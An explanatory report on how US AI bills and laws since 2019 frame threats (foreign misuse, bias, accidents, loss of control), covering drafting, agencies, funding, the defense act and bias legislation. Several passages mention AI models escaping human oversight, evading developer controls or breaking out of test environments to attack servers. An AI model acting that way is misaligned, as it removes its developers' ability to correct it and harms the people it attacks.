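# How United States AI legislation has framed threats since 2019

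## What a threat model is in a bill, and how a bill becomes an agency's duty

Members of Congress and state legislatures have introduced hundreds of bills about artificial intelligence (AI) in recent years. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) lists their subjects as safety, discrimination, national security, labor and innovation. Some bills would restrict what companies may build or sell, while others would give a public agency a task, such as writing standards or testing models. The states have moved fastest. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) counts one state AI law in 2016 and more than 131 by 2024. Congress has passed no comprehensive AI statute, and many of the federal provisions that became law were part of larger acts, especially the annual defense policy act.

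A threat model is a statement of what could go wrong, who or what would cause it, and who would be harmed. The term comes from computer security, where engineers write down the attackers they expect before deciding what to defend. Every bill has some threat model behind it, but legislators seldom write it out under that name, so readers usually have to infer it from the text. Framing is the choice of which threat the law is about, made in a bill's findings, definitions and duties.

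Because no bill can cover everything, framing in this sense need not be spin. Carvão and colleagues sort the aims of AI policy into safety, national security, civil rights, antitrust and industrial policy, and argue that policymakers always choose some mix of them based on values and political feasibility. Migineishvili and colleagues, however, draw on earlier legal scholarship to warn that laws built around "risk" take the spread of AI for granted and can hide the harms that are hardest to count. Their own study of 18 reports by state AI committees found that the committees discussed benefits more than risks and covered the risks briefly. Those reports advise legislators, so they are better evidence of what lawmakers hear before drafting bills than of what lawmakers enact.

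### Four threats, and some harms outside them

Four threat models recur in AI bills since 2019, and they differ mainly in who or what does the damage.

Misuse by foreign adversaries is harm that states such as China, or people acting for them, cause using AI, including stolen American AI. In November 2025, for instance, the AI developer Anthropic reported that hackers it judged to be working for the Chinese state had used its coding tool to target about thirty organizations.

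Bias is systematically worse treatment of some groups by an automated system, which many bills call "algorithmic discrimination". Amazon abandoned an experimental recruiting program after its engineers found that it marked down résumés containing the word "women's". The program had learned to do this from past applications, most of them from men, though nobody had set out to exclude women.

An accident is unintended harm from an AI system that fails or behaves unreliably. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Its software had detected her but never classified her as a pedestrian.

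Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its developers' intent in a way they cannot reliably stop or correct. In a September 2026 letter to Senate leaders, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and its fellow signatories wrote of models "escaping human oversight and even committing cybersecurity crimes" (ARI, 2026). A month earlier, Representative Suhas Subramanyam had called for containment language in a pending bill, the FRONTIER Act, after an incident involving the developer OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*).

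The categories overlap. When an AI agent breaks out of its test environment and attacks a company's servers, the company may suffer the same damage as from a foreign hacker, but a law to prevent it has to restrain a different party. Bills also use the term "catastrophic risk" for very large harm, usually defined by a number of deaths or an amount of damage. The harm can come from a foreign attack, an accident or a loss of control. The term tends to leave out bias, because thousands of unfair rejections may never meet such a threshold.

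Some harms fit none of the four neatly. A person who makes a deepfake (a realistic fake image, video or recording) of a classmate is misusing a system that works as designed, but is not a foreign adversary. A company that replaces its call center with software may put people out of work without any malfunction or discrimination. Harm to children from chatbots sometimes resembles an accident and sometimes results from a product built to hold attention. The ARI letter treats child safety separately. Its signatories call for more protections against chatbots but leave them off their minimum list for a federal law on the most advanced systems.

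### Where the threat sits in the text

Attorneys who draft bills for members of the House first identify the problem to be solved, according to the House Office of the Legislative Counsel's *Introduction to Legislative Drafting* (2026). They then narrow the threat model by settling whom the policy covers, which agency will carry it out, what happens to people who disobey, and when it takes effect.

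Findings, the opening statements of fact in which Congress explains its concern, are the weakest part of a bill's text, though they seem the natural place to look for the threat. The drafting office regards them as "generally unnecessary" and expects members who want them to supply a first draft. *Understanding Federal Legislation* (Killion, 2022), a guide from Congress's research service, explains that findings matter chiefly where Congress must justify its power, for example to regulate speech or to enter a field that normally belongs to the states. Definitions carry far more weight because a defined term keeps its statutory meaning wherever the definition applies, even when that meaning differs from everyday usage.

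An invented bill makes the difference visible. Call it the Model Incident Reporting Act:

- Section 1, findings. Foreign governments are trying to steal advanced American AI models.
- Section 2, definitions. "Covered model" means an AI model whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations. "Incident" means the theft or hostile use of a covered model by a foreign government or its agents.
- Section 3, duty. The developer of a covered model shall report each incident to the Secretary of Commerce within three days.
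- Section 4, penalty. A developer that fails to report an incident shall pay up to $1 million.

Now leave everything alone except the definition of "incident".

| "Incident" means | What the developer must watch | Whom the department needs to read the reports |
|---|---|---|
| Theft or hostile use by a foreign government | Security logs and suspicious customers | Counterintelligence staff |
| Injury or damage from a malfunction | Customers' reports of failures | Engineers and accident investigators |
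| A model evading its developer's controls | The model's conduct in testing and in use inside the company | Specialists in testing models |
| Worse treatment of a job applicant because of race or sex | Hiring decisions that other companies make | Statisticians and civil rights lawyers |

The last version barely works. A developer does not see which applicants its customers reject, so the drafter would have to rewrite the duty so that it binds employers. The drafter would also have to drop the definition of "covered model", because a program that ranks résumés may need only a tiny fraction of 10²⁶ operations. Changing the threat moves the burden from a few AI laboratories to thousands of ordinary businesses. The findings about foreign theft could stay at the top of every version. They generally would not override the plain language below them, as Killion notes of general statements of purpose.

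Changing a single word can also change what a bill requires. The bill says that "incident" means foreign theft, which excludes accidents. If it said "includes" instead, the department could argue that accidents count too. If "shall report" became "may report", reporting would be optional. Without section 4, the duty would remain, but Killion cautions that a prohibition with no enforcement mechanism may not change anyone's conduct.

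The figure of 10²⁶ operations in the invented bill is a compute threshold, the amount of training computation above which a rule applies. An operation is one elementary calculation, such as an addition or a multiplication. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, would need about 116 days to reach the threshold. Drafters use such thresholds to identify frontier models, the most capable of their time, because a developer can calculate a model's training computation before anyone uses it, and because more computation has generally produced more capable models. However, computation is only a proxy for danger, and it is a poor proxy for bias.

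The choice of agency also expresses a threat model, and five agencies recur in AI bills:

- The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, develops measurements and guidance that companies mostly follow by choice.
- The Department of Commerce controls exports of advanced chips. In three frontier bills of late 2026 it would also house a new AI regulator, as Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet*.
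- The Federal Trade Commission, which dates from 1914, takes companies to court over unfair or deceptive practices.
- The Department of Energy runs national laboratories that have supercomputers and expertise in nuclear weapons.
- The Department of Homeland Security helps to protect power grids, pipelines and other critical infrastructure, including from cyberattack.

If the invented bill sent its reports to the Federal Trade Commission, consumer protection lawyers would receive news of Chinese espionage.

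A clause on preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, can matter more than all the duties in a bill. A bill can provide for preemption or rule it out. If it does neither, Killion explains, a court presumes that Congress left state law in place, but asks, among other things, whether anyone could obey both laws at once. A draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published in June 2026 would have displaced state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The signatories of the ARI letter wanted a federal minimum that states could add to. By December that position had gained support. Hashim and colleagues found that none of the three leading frontier bills would override stronger state laws. Preemption makes a bill's framing of threats important, because a federal act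 about foreign theft that displaced every state law on AI development would cancel state rules on accidents without replacing them.

### From introduction to rule

Members of Congress sometimes publish a discussion draft of a bill for comment before formally introducing it. A bill is introduced when a member files it in the House or Senate, and enacted only when it becomes law. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025), an introduced bill normally goes to the committee with jurisdiction over its subject. The House may divide a bill among several committees, while the Senate usually sends it to the one whose subject predominates. A bill's wording therefore influences which committees can revise it. A bill about stolen models is more likely to go to the committees on commerce, foreign affairs or defense, and one about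 hiring to those on labor.

Most bills stop in committee. Each committee receives far more bills than it can handle, and its chair decides which will get a hearing, where witnesses testify, or a markup, where members vote on amendments. A majority vote at the end of the markup sends the bill to the full chamber but doesn't guarantee a vote there. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in mid-September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, described three Senate proposals with no vote scheduled: Kennedy's proposed bill, a ban on superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) from Senator Bernie Sanders, and a safety bill from Senator Josh Hawley.

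In the House, majority party leaders control the schedule, and a bill can pass by simple majority, or by two-thirds under a fast procedure that bars floor amendments. In the Senate, opponents can prolong debate until, usually, three-fifths of senators vote to end it. Both chambers must then approve identical text. The President has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto it, and Congress can override a veto only with a two-thirds vote in each chamber. A bill that has not finished this process when the two-year Congress ends dies, and its sponsors must reintroduce it. For AI bills pending in December 2026, that date is January 3, 2027.

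Enactment gives an agency its mandate, the duties and powers under which it acts. Some duties need no further law, such as an order from Congress for NIST to write a report. When a statute must bind private companies in detail, the agency often makes rules. It publishes a proposed rule, takes public comments and issues a final rule, which has legal force. In the invented bill, the Commerce Department might use a rule to settle what evidence of foreign involvement triggers a report. It could not add accidents to the list, because Congress's definition excluded them. How tightly a statute's wording limits an agency in practice depends on courts as well as drafters.

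### Authorization, money and the defense act

A mandate does not itself fund the work it requires. *Authorizations and the Appropriations Process* (Saturno, 2023) distinguishes authorizations, which define what the government may or must do and can create an agency or program, from appropriations, which let an agency commit money from the Treasury. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense* (2026), a November draft, follows the typical form. It states that sums "are appropriated, out of any money in the Treasury", then gives exact amounts, such as $56,052,343,000 for Army personnel.

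Congress can authorize a program and then fund it in part or not at all. Suppose the Commerce Department received the invented bill's reports but no money to read them. Its duty would remain, Saturno explains, because a shortage of funds alone does not repeal a statute, but the department could not simply take money that Congress had provided for something else. Congress can also explicitly forbid spending on a duty, which blocks the work but leaves the statute in place. An agency may therefore do very little about a danger that an AI law names and assigns to it.

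The National Defense Authorization Act is the annual defense policy law. The fiscal 2025 act ran to 794 pages and authorized $883.7 billion but provided none of it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025), that was the 64th consecutive fiscal year with such an act. Partly because of this record, members attach legislation to it that belongs to other committees. A sponsor whose AI bill has no prospect of its own floor vote can try to add the text to the defense act, which Congress reliably finishes. By mid-October 2026, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the fiscal 2027 act (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*).

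This route plausibly favors some threats over others. The armed services committees manage the bill, and they need an explanation for a provision on biased lending but not for one on Chinese use of AI. Non-defense provisions can still get in. The final text of the fiscal 2026 act included survivor benefits for the families of firefighters who die of job-related cancers, according to Ripon Advance's *Several Nunn-backed provisions secured in final NDAA* (2025). A non-defense provision needs enough support in both parties that nobody will endanger the whole act by fighting over it.

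### Executive orders

Presidents can also assign work to agencies by executive order, without new legislation. Richards (2021) explains in *Executive Orders* that a valid order has the force of law, although no statute gives the President a general power to issue one. The order's legal force comes from the Constitution or from powers that Congress has delegated. An order cannot let an agency spend more than Congress has appropriated. Under House rules, it also does not count as authorization for new appropriations unless it derives from a statute.

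The greater weakness of an executive order is that a new President can revoke it at once, whereas a statute stays in force until Congress repeals it or it reaches an expiry date. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* (2024) gives the example of a 1992 order by George H. W. Bush that required federal contractors to tell their employees they need not join a union. Bill Clinton reversed it in 1993, George W. Bush reversed Clinton in 2001, and Barack Obama reversed Bush in 2009. AI policy has already changed in this way once. President Biden's 2023 order directed federal agencies to oversee AI development, and after the 2024 election, as Migineishvili and colleagues recount, the Trump administration began to dismantle that policy as a barrier to innovation. Agencies whose AI work rested on the order alone had no statute to support it.

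## Bias bills and the absence of a federal bias law, 2019 to 2025

Congress has never passed a statute on AI bias in private companies, so federal agencies have had to act against it under older laws. Bias was the first danger from AI, apart from crashes of self-driving cars, for which members of Congress proposed binding duties on companies. Democrats introduced the Algorithmic Accountability Act in April 2019 and again in 2022, 2023 and 2025, but no committee voted on any version.

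### Why bias came first

By 2019 researchers had measured bias in products already on the market. That May, at the House Committee on Oversight and Reform hearing *Facial Recognition Technology* (2019), the MIT researcher Joy Buolamwini described her audits of programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph. Systems from IBM, Microsoft and Amazon were wrong about lighter-skinned men no more than 1 percent of the time, but the worst error rate for darker-skinned women was over 30 percent. Buolamwini blamed the choice of data. One NIST collection of faces was 75 percent male and 80 percent lighter-skinned, so a program could score well on it and still do poorly on women and darker-skinned people.

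Police use facial recognition for a different task, matching a face to a name. NIST tested that task in a December 2019 study and found the highest rates of false matches for Black women, as the privacy group EPIC notes in *FTC Targets Rite Aid's Discriminatory Use of Facial Recognition*. Sponsors of later bills cited the top of the range, "up to 100 times" more errors for some groups than for white men. According to Biometric Update's *US federal lawmakers reintroduce biometric surveillance moratorium*, the sponsors' 2021 announcement relied on the worst-performing algorithm in NIST's tests. NIST also found some highly accurate algorithms with no detectable gap between groups, so its study supports testing products more than banning all of them.

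Senators Ron Wyden and Cory Booker and Representative Yvette Clarke cited two other cases when they announced their Algorithmic Accountability Act in *Wyden, Booker, Clarke Introduce Bill Requiring Companies To Target Bias* (2019). One was Amazon's abandoned recruiting program, and the other was a federal charge that Facebook had broken the Fair Housing Act by letting advertisers discriminate by race, religion and disability.

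Discrimination in housing, hiring and credit had been illegal for decades, so the sponsors did not have to argue that the law should address it. They thought the law also needed to require companies to look for it. Wyden told the Senate that companies were doing far too little to assess whether their own algorithms increased discrimination (Congressional Record, 2019).

### What the 2019 bill required

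The bill covered only companies under the jurisdiction of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). That excluded banks and government bodies, including courts, although Wyden's speech mentioned algorithms that help decide who gets a mortgage and who goes to jail. A company also had to have more than $50 million in average annual receipts, hold personal information on more than 1 million consumers or consumer devices, or be a data broker, meaning a firm that sells information about people who are not its customers.

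The duties attached to "high-risk" automated decision systems. A system counted as high-risk if it posed a significant risk of biased, unfair or inaccurate decisions, or a significant risk to privacy. It also counted if it evaluated people extensively in ways that seriously affected them, processed many people's data on traits such as race or health, or systematically monitored a large public place. For each such system the company had to write an impact assessment that would:

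- describe the system's design, training, data and purpose;
- weigh its benefits against its costs, considering how long the company kept personal data and whether consumers could see and contest the results;
- assess the risks to privacy and security, and the risk of inaccurate, unfair, biased or discriminatory decisions;
- set out the measures the company would take to reduce those risks.

The bill would have given the FTC two years to turn these requirements into regulations and let it decide how often companies must reassess existing systems. Companies would have had to assess new systems before using them, consult outside auditors and experts where reasonably possible, and "reasonably address" what they found. They would not have had to publish the assessments or send them to the FTC. The FTC or a state attorney general could have sued over a breach as an unfair or deceptive practice.

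The bill did not define bias or fairness, and it set no limit on how unequal a system's results could be. The threat it addressed was a careless company that never checks its systems, rather than one that intends to discriminate.

### What changed in 2022, 2023 and 2025

The sponsors rewrote the bill in 2022. In *Clarke, Wyden and Booker Introduce Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2022* (2022), the Office of Rep. Yvette Clarke stressed transparency about automated systems used in decisions on college, health care and homes. The new text also covered the software's suppliers and required companies to report to the FTC.

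| | 2019 | 2022, 2023 and 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Main size test | Over $50 million in receipts, or data on over 1 million consumers or devices, or a data broker | Over $50 million in receipts or $250 million in equity, or data on over 1 million consumers, households or devices for use in automated decisions |
| Suppliers | Covered only if they met the main test | Covered above $5 million in receipts or $25 million in equity, if they sell for use by a company that meets the main test |
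| What triggers the duty | A "high-risk" system | A "critical decision" about, for example, a job, loan, home, school place or medical care |
| What the FTC receives | No regular reports | A summary report before deployment and every year after |
| What the public sees | Whatever the company chooses to publish | A public repository at the FTC |

The 2019 bill would probably not have covered a firm with $6 million in receipts that sells résumé-ranking software to a large retailer. Under the later versions, both the software firm and the retailer would have duties, and the retailer could ask the software firm for the information it needed for its own assessment.

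The assessment became far more detailed. The *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2025* would require a company to compare a new system with the process it replaces and test how well the system works before and after launch. The company would also have to evaluate differences in performance by race, sex, age, disability, religion, family status, socioeconomic status and veteran status, and by combinations of these. It would have to record why it left any harmful effect in place, and any part of the assessment it could not carry out, for example because demographic data were too sensitive to collect.

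The FTC would again have two years to write the rules, which would take effect two years after that, so a bill enacted in 2022 could have left companies without a binding duty until 2026.

The *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2023* has the same definitions, thresholds and FTC duties as the 2022 version. But in their release, *Wyden, Booker and Clarke Introduce Bill to Regulate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the sponsors presented it as a bill for generative AI, the kind behind ChatGPT, which OpenAI had launched ten months earlier. The bill's definition already covered any software whose output serves as a basis for a decision, so the text did not need to change. According to the release, the FTC would also get 75 more staff.

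### Facial recognition and the AI Civil Rights Act

Facial recognition was the only subject on which both parties wanted a bill. At the May 2019 hearing, the committee's Democratic chair, Elijah Cummings, and its senior Republican, Jim Jordan, agreed that government use needed limits. Mark Meadows, another Republican, told Cummings that the subject "brings progressives and conservatives together", as VentureBeat's *Facial recognition moratorium receives bipartisan support in Congress* reported. Their reasons differed. Cummings spoke of misidentified women and minorities and of police monitoring protesters in Baltimore, while Jordan spoke of government agents tracking people at political rallies and did not mention bias.

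Cummings planned a moratorium on facial recognition that would last until Congress legislated and give the industry time to fix a defective product, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan thumbs down to facial recognition technology*. He died that October. The Facial Recognition and Biometric Technology Moratorium Act, which Democrats introduced in 2020, 2021 and 2023, went much further. It would have barred federal agencies from using the technology until Congress passed another act, and withheld grants from state and local bodies without their own moratoriums, according to the Office of Rep. Pramila Jayapal's *Jayapal, Markey Lead Colleagues on Legislation to Ban Government Use* (2023). The sponsors argued that the technology was biased, citing several wrongful arrests of Black men after false matches.

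A more accurate algorithm can answer that argument, but it also makes surveillance more effective. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, endorsed the 2023 bill because it considers government face surveillance harmful even if perfectly accurate. By February 2026 the sponsors had largely adopted this reasoning. The bill described in *Markey, Jayapal, Merkley, Wyden Introduce Bill to Ban ICE and CBP Use* (2026) covers only the two main immigration enforcement agencies, and its sponsors justified it by citing the harms of surveillance and the punishment of dissent.

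The *Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025*, which Senator Edward Markey first introduced in 2024 and Clarke brought to the House, is the strongest of the bias bills. It would forbid companies to sell or use algorithms that discriminate in consequential decisions. Its definition of discrimination includes disparate impact, which occurs when a rule that is neutral on its face excludes one group much more often than another without sufficient justification, even if unintentionally. The bill would also require independent audits and let individuals sue. It would make biased results unlawful, whereas the Algorithmic Accountability Act would have companies look for bias and try to reduce it.

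### Why none became law

Reuters expected the 2019 bill to struggle in a Republican Senate (*U.S. lawmakers propose bill to fight bias in tech companies' algorithms*, carried by the Lincoln Daily News). Party control explains only part of why the bills stalled. Democrats held both chambers in 2021 and 2022, but the 2022 House bill still went no further than a subcommittee, according to Congress Docket's *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2022*.

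Committee jurisdiction was one obstacle, because bias affects hiring, lending, housing and policing, which different committees oversee. The sponsors' bill went to the commerce committees because it gave the work to the FTC. The moratorium bill went to Senate Judiciary, and a Wyden privacy bill that also required algorithm assessments went to Finance. The commerce committees were working on a larger project, a general law on personal data, and bias became one clause in the bill they were negotiating.

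In July 2022 the House Energy and Commerce Committee voted 53 to 2 to approve the American Data Privacy and Protection Act. The bill would have prohibited companies from using personal data in ways that discriminate by race, religion, sex or disability, and required the largest data holders to assess their algorithms. Republicans accepted these provisions as part of a bargain that would also have displaced many state privacy laws. California's leaders objected to the preemption, the chair of the Senate Commerce Committee thought the enforcement too weak, and the bill never reached the House floor. A successor in 2024 began with similar civil rights language. The House members leading the effort removed that language in June to win Republican votes, civil rights groups withdrew their support, and the committee canceled its markup.

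After that, the parties moved further apart. LegiScan's *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2025* lists 31 sponsors for the House bill, all Democrats. The Senate bill had eight sponsors, also all Democrats, down from twelve in 2023. The main House draft on AI in 2026 left out bias.

### The opponents' case

The Center for Data Innovation's *How to Fix the Algorithmic Accountability Act* (2019) objected that the bill singled out large firms although small ones could do as much harm, and that it misunderstood how developers build software. It recommended that Congress study the problem before regulating. Other critics in industry asked why a company should have to audit a program but not the managers whose judgment it replaces. The 2022 version addressed some of these objections by covering small suppliers, making assessment continuous and requiring companies to compare a new system with the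 process it replaced. It also required much more documentation.

A later objection is that a ban on disparate impact pushes developers to falsify a model's output whenever groups really do differ in what the model measures. President Trump's December 2025 executive order on state AI laws raised this objection to Colorado's 2024 law on algorithmic discrimination.

The critics' concern can be illustrated with a hypothetical employer that receives job applications from 1,000 men and 1,000 women, of whom 800 men and 600 women can do the work. A perfect test would pass exactly those people. The women's pass rate would then be 75 percent of the men's, below the 80 percent threshold that federal guidelines have used since 1978 to flag possible disparate impact. To reach 80 percent, the employer would have to pass 40 women who cannot do the work or fail 50 men who can.

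The law does not require this. An employer may keep a test that is job-related and necessary to the business, unless a less discriminatory alternative would work as well. Since 1991, federal law has also forbidden employers to adjust test scores by race or sex. Critics reply that defending a test in court is expensive, so cautious firms will alter the results in advance. That is plausible but hard to measure.

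They also assume that the model measures the right thing, and bias often enters there. Booker's 2023 examples included hospital software that understated the needs of Black patients. A widely used program of this kind used the predicted cost of a patient's care as a stand-in for illness. Because less money had been spent on Black patients, it rated them healthier than they were. Correcting that bias made the output more accurate.

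The objection therefore applies strongly to the AI Civil Rights Act but much less to the Algorithmic Accountability Act. The second bill would let a company leave a disparity in place if it could justify doing so, for example because fixing it would break civil rights law.

### What agencies did under older laws

Meanwhile, federal agencies brought cases under existing laws. In June 2022, Facebook's parent company, Meta, settled the housing case with the Justice Department and agreed to change how it delivers housing ads. In 2023, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces job discrimination law, obtained $365,000 from a tutoring company whose software rejected women over 55 and men over 60.

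The FTC's case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid shows how far an agency could go. According to the complaint, filed in December 2023, the company used facial recognition in hundreds of stores from 2012 to 2020 to spot suspected shoplifters. It built a database of tens of thousands of images, many of poor quality, and did not test the software's accuracy. The system produced thousands of false matches, some with people who had been added to the database for incidents thousands of miles away. Employees followed flagged customers, searched them, ordered them out or called the police.

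The complaint described two racial disparities. False matches were more likely in stores in mostly Black and Asian areas than in mostly white ones, partly because of the technology. The other disparity was in where managers installed facial recognition. According to the complaint's figures, quoted by EFF, about 80 percent of all Rite Aid stores were in areas where white people were the largest group, but about 60 percent of the stores with facial recognition were in other areas.

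No AI statute covered Rite Aid's conduct, so the FTC relied on its general power over unfair practices, which requires it to show a substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that benefits did not outweigh. Bias therefore served as evidence that Rite Aid had injured people and had failed to take reasonable care, and was not itself the offense.

The FTC's settlement with Rite Aid barred the company from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years. It also required Rite Aid to delete the images and any algorithms built from them, and to adopt safeguards for any future biometric system. A federal judge entered the order in February 2024, according to the FTC's *In the Matter of Rite Aid Corporation*.

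The order applied to one company and came more than three years after the conduct had stopped. The 2019 bill would have required any large chain that systematically monitored its stores to carry out an assessment beforehand. The later versions might not have required one, because they dropped the clause on public places, and ejecting a shopper is not clearly a "critical decision" about health care or any other subject on their list.

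### After January 2025

The law firm Perkins Coie had predicted in *FTC Signals Tough Line* that the FTC would keep using its unfairness power to require safeguards of this kind. President Trump took office in January 2025 and revoked Biden's AI order on his first day. A week later the EEOC removed its guidance on AI in hiring from its website. In April an executive order told agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement the lowest priority, on the ground that it pressures employers into racial balancing.

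The reversal then reached pending cases and rules. The EEOC moved to close its disparate-impact investigations by the end of September, and in December the Justice Department repealed its own disparate-impact rules for recipients of federal money. NIST was told to remove diversity, equity and inclusion from its voluntary risk framework, which treats harmful bias as one of the things to manage.

The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 ordered a review of past FTC settlements that might burden AI innovation. By that autumn, the Rite Aid order applied to little, because the company had gone bankrupt a second time and closed its last stores.

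The civil rights statutes remain in force, including the ban on disparate impact that Congress wrote into employment law in 1991, and private plaintiffs can still sue. In May 2025 a federal judge in California let a nationwide collective action proceed on the claim that Workday's hiring software disadvantages applicants over 40. Plaintiffs must usually find such disparities from outside the company, without the assessments that the Algorithmic Accountability Act would have required companies to make.

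## Defense and rivalry with China: what Congress enacted, 2018 to 2025

While the bias bills stayed in committee, Congress was writing AI law through its annual defense policy acts. Every act from fiscal 2019 to fiscal 2026 contains instructions about AI, most of them for the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. The recurring danger in these acts is a rival state, usually China, that overtakes the United States in AI, uses AI against Americans, or steals and sabotages American systems.

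### A definition of AI and a commission

President Trump signed the fiscal 2019 defense authorization act on August 13, 2018. Its section 238 required the Defense Department to put one senior official in charge of AI. According to Inside Global Tech's *NDAA Renewal Addresses Uses and Implications of AI in National Security Context* (2018), that official had to write guidance on which AI work to classify, help develop ethical and legal policies for using AI in operations, and finish a study of the technology's progress within a year.

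Section 238 also defined AI, in five parts. A system counts if it fits any one of them:

- it performs tasks in unpredictable circumstances without significant human oversight, or learns from data;
- it solves tasks that require human-like perception, planning, communication or physical action;
- its designers meant it to think or act like a human;
- it is a set of techniques, such as machine learning, for approximating a cognitive task;
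- its designers meant it to act rationally, pursuing goals by perceiving, reasoning and deciding.

The list opens with "includes", so it is not exhaustive. Dalton argues in *John S. McCain National Defense Authorization Act*, a commentary for the policy group Aspen Digital, that this breadth suited the department because it gave a large bureaucracy one shared term, justified spending on many kinds of program, and left room for techniques not yet invented. But Dalton points out that basic statistical models could qualify, which gives offices and contractors an incentive to relabel ordinary software as AI to win funding.

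A loose definition does limited harm when the law only requires a department to coordinate or study. If the department reviews a scheduling program that is not really AI, it wastes some staff time. In a law with penalties, the same wording would leave companies unsure whether they had to comply. Later federal definitions still borrowed from this one, and Congress used it again in December 2025 for a committee on systems far more advanced than any that existed in 2018.

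The definition mentions no enemy. The motive was partly China's state-backed investment in AI, which worried defense officials at the time, as Dalton recounts. The same act also effectively barred the government from using equipment from the Chinese telecommunications companies Huawei and ZTE.

The act also created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, with up to fifteen members chosen by the administration and the leaders of congressional committees. Congress told the commission to consider rivalry as well as the risks of military AI, its implications for international law, ethics, and standards for sharing data, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Defense Authorization Act Creates New Commission* (2018). Jim Langevin, a Democrat, and Elise Stefanik, a Republican, had worked together in the House to establish it, according to their joint statement in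 Vote Smart's *Langevin, Stefanik Amendments on Artificial Intelligence and National Security*. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, chaired the commission. Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, was vice chair, and the members included executives from Amazon, Google and Oracle.

### What the commission concluded in 2021

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence approved its *Final Report* in March 2021. Schmidt and Work, the chair and vice chair, wrote in their letter that America was "not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era". The report supported this judgment by arguing that China had the means to overtake the United States as the world leader in AI within a decade, and that Russia, China and others were already conducting cyberattacks and disinformation campaigns that AI would make worse. It also warned that foreign governments were collecting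 data on Americans to manipulate or coerce individuals, and that terrorists and criminals would get cheap AI tools, from deepfakes to lethal drones.

Its main remedy was to adopt AI faster. It argued that human operators could not keep up with automated cyberattacks, drone swarms or missiles without AI of their own. It wanted the armed forces and intelligence agencies to be "AI-ready" by 2025.

The executive summary presents the other dangers largely as obstacles to that goal. The commission reasoned that if AI systems often failed, commanders would not adopt them and Congress would not fund them, so the government had to invest in reliability and testing. It likewise treated civil rights as a condition of public trust and a point of contrast with authoritarian states, though it also wanted people harmed by government AI to be able to seek redress. It warned that autonomous weapons could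 cause unintended escalation, and it urged the United States to affirm that only humans may authorize the use of nuclear weapons, a subject Congress took up in the fiscal 2025 act. The summary does not include AI systems that resist their developers among the threats.

Congress put nineteen of the commission's recommendations into the fiscal 2021 defense act, two months before the commission published its final report, according to a former commission spokesperson cited in The Batch's *U.S. AI Strategy In Gear* (2021). They included military measures, such as testing recruits for computational thinking, and civilian ones, such as funding AI research outside defense. The act also contained the National AI Initiative Act, which coordinates federal AI research.

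Langevin and Stefanik won nearly a dozen more amendments based on the commission's work in the following year's House committee bill, according to Defense Daily's *Lawmakers Secure Several AI Commission Recommendations In HASC's FY '22 NDAA*. Section 247 of the final fiscal 2022 act, reproduced in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *FY2022 NDAA, Section 247*, let the Defense Department refuse the recommendations but required the Secretary of Defense to report each year for two years on whether the department would carry out each one. The report had to give a timeline and the resources needed for each recommendation the department accepted, and a reason for each one it refused.

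Congress was slower to act on the larger and costlier proposals. The commission had proposed a technology council under the Vice President, an academy to train civilian technologists for government, and non-defense AI research spending of $32 billion a year by 2026. Congress created neither the council nor the academy, and in May 2024 a bipartisan group of senators was still asking for the $32 billion. Congress moved faster on the commission's call to rebuild American chip manufacturing, providing about $52 billion for chips in the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022.

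The Batch also reports the main criticism of the commission, that urging rapid military adoption of AI could set off an arms race like the nuclear one and make the rivalry it described more dangerous. To address this, the commission proposed talks with competitors on crisis stability and international standards for autonomous weapons, but rejected a global ban on them.

### Foreign deepfakes and forged media

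Congress legislated on foreign disinformation before the commission finished its work. Section 5709 of the fiscal 2020 act, which Trump signed in December 2019, gave the Director of National Intelligence 180 days to report on how foreign governments were using or might use deepfakes to spread disinformation. The director also had to notify Congress of credible information that a foreign entity was trying to use deepfakes to influence American elections or domestic politics. A companion section authorized up to $5 million in prizes for tools that detect deepfakes, but neither section provided help for people whose classmates or former partners had made deepfakes of them.

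A year later Congress framed the same technology differently in the Identifying Outputs of Generative Adversarial Networks Act, or IOGAN Act. The act is named for a method that trains two programs against each other, one producing fake images and the other trying to spot them. It directs the National Science Foundation to support research on detecting manipulated media, and NIST to support work on the measurements and standards needed for detection. The research duty names no foreign government, so it covers a forged video from any source. But it produces grants and papers, while the 2019 law requires an official to tell Congress about particular foreign operations.

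Section 589F of the fiscal 2021 act ordered a study, within 150 days, of how outsiders exploit the personal information of service members and their families and target them with deceptive material online.

### Protecting American AI from attack

From 2023, Congress paid more attention to attacks on AI systems themselves. The fiscal 2024 act set up a "bug bounty" program, which pays outsiders to report flaws in the large general-purpose models that the military might use, according to Axios' *What you need to know about AI in the NDAA* (2023).

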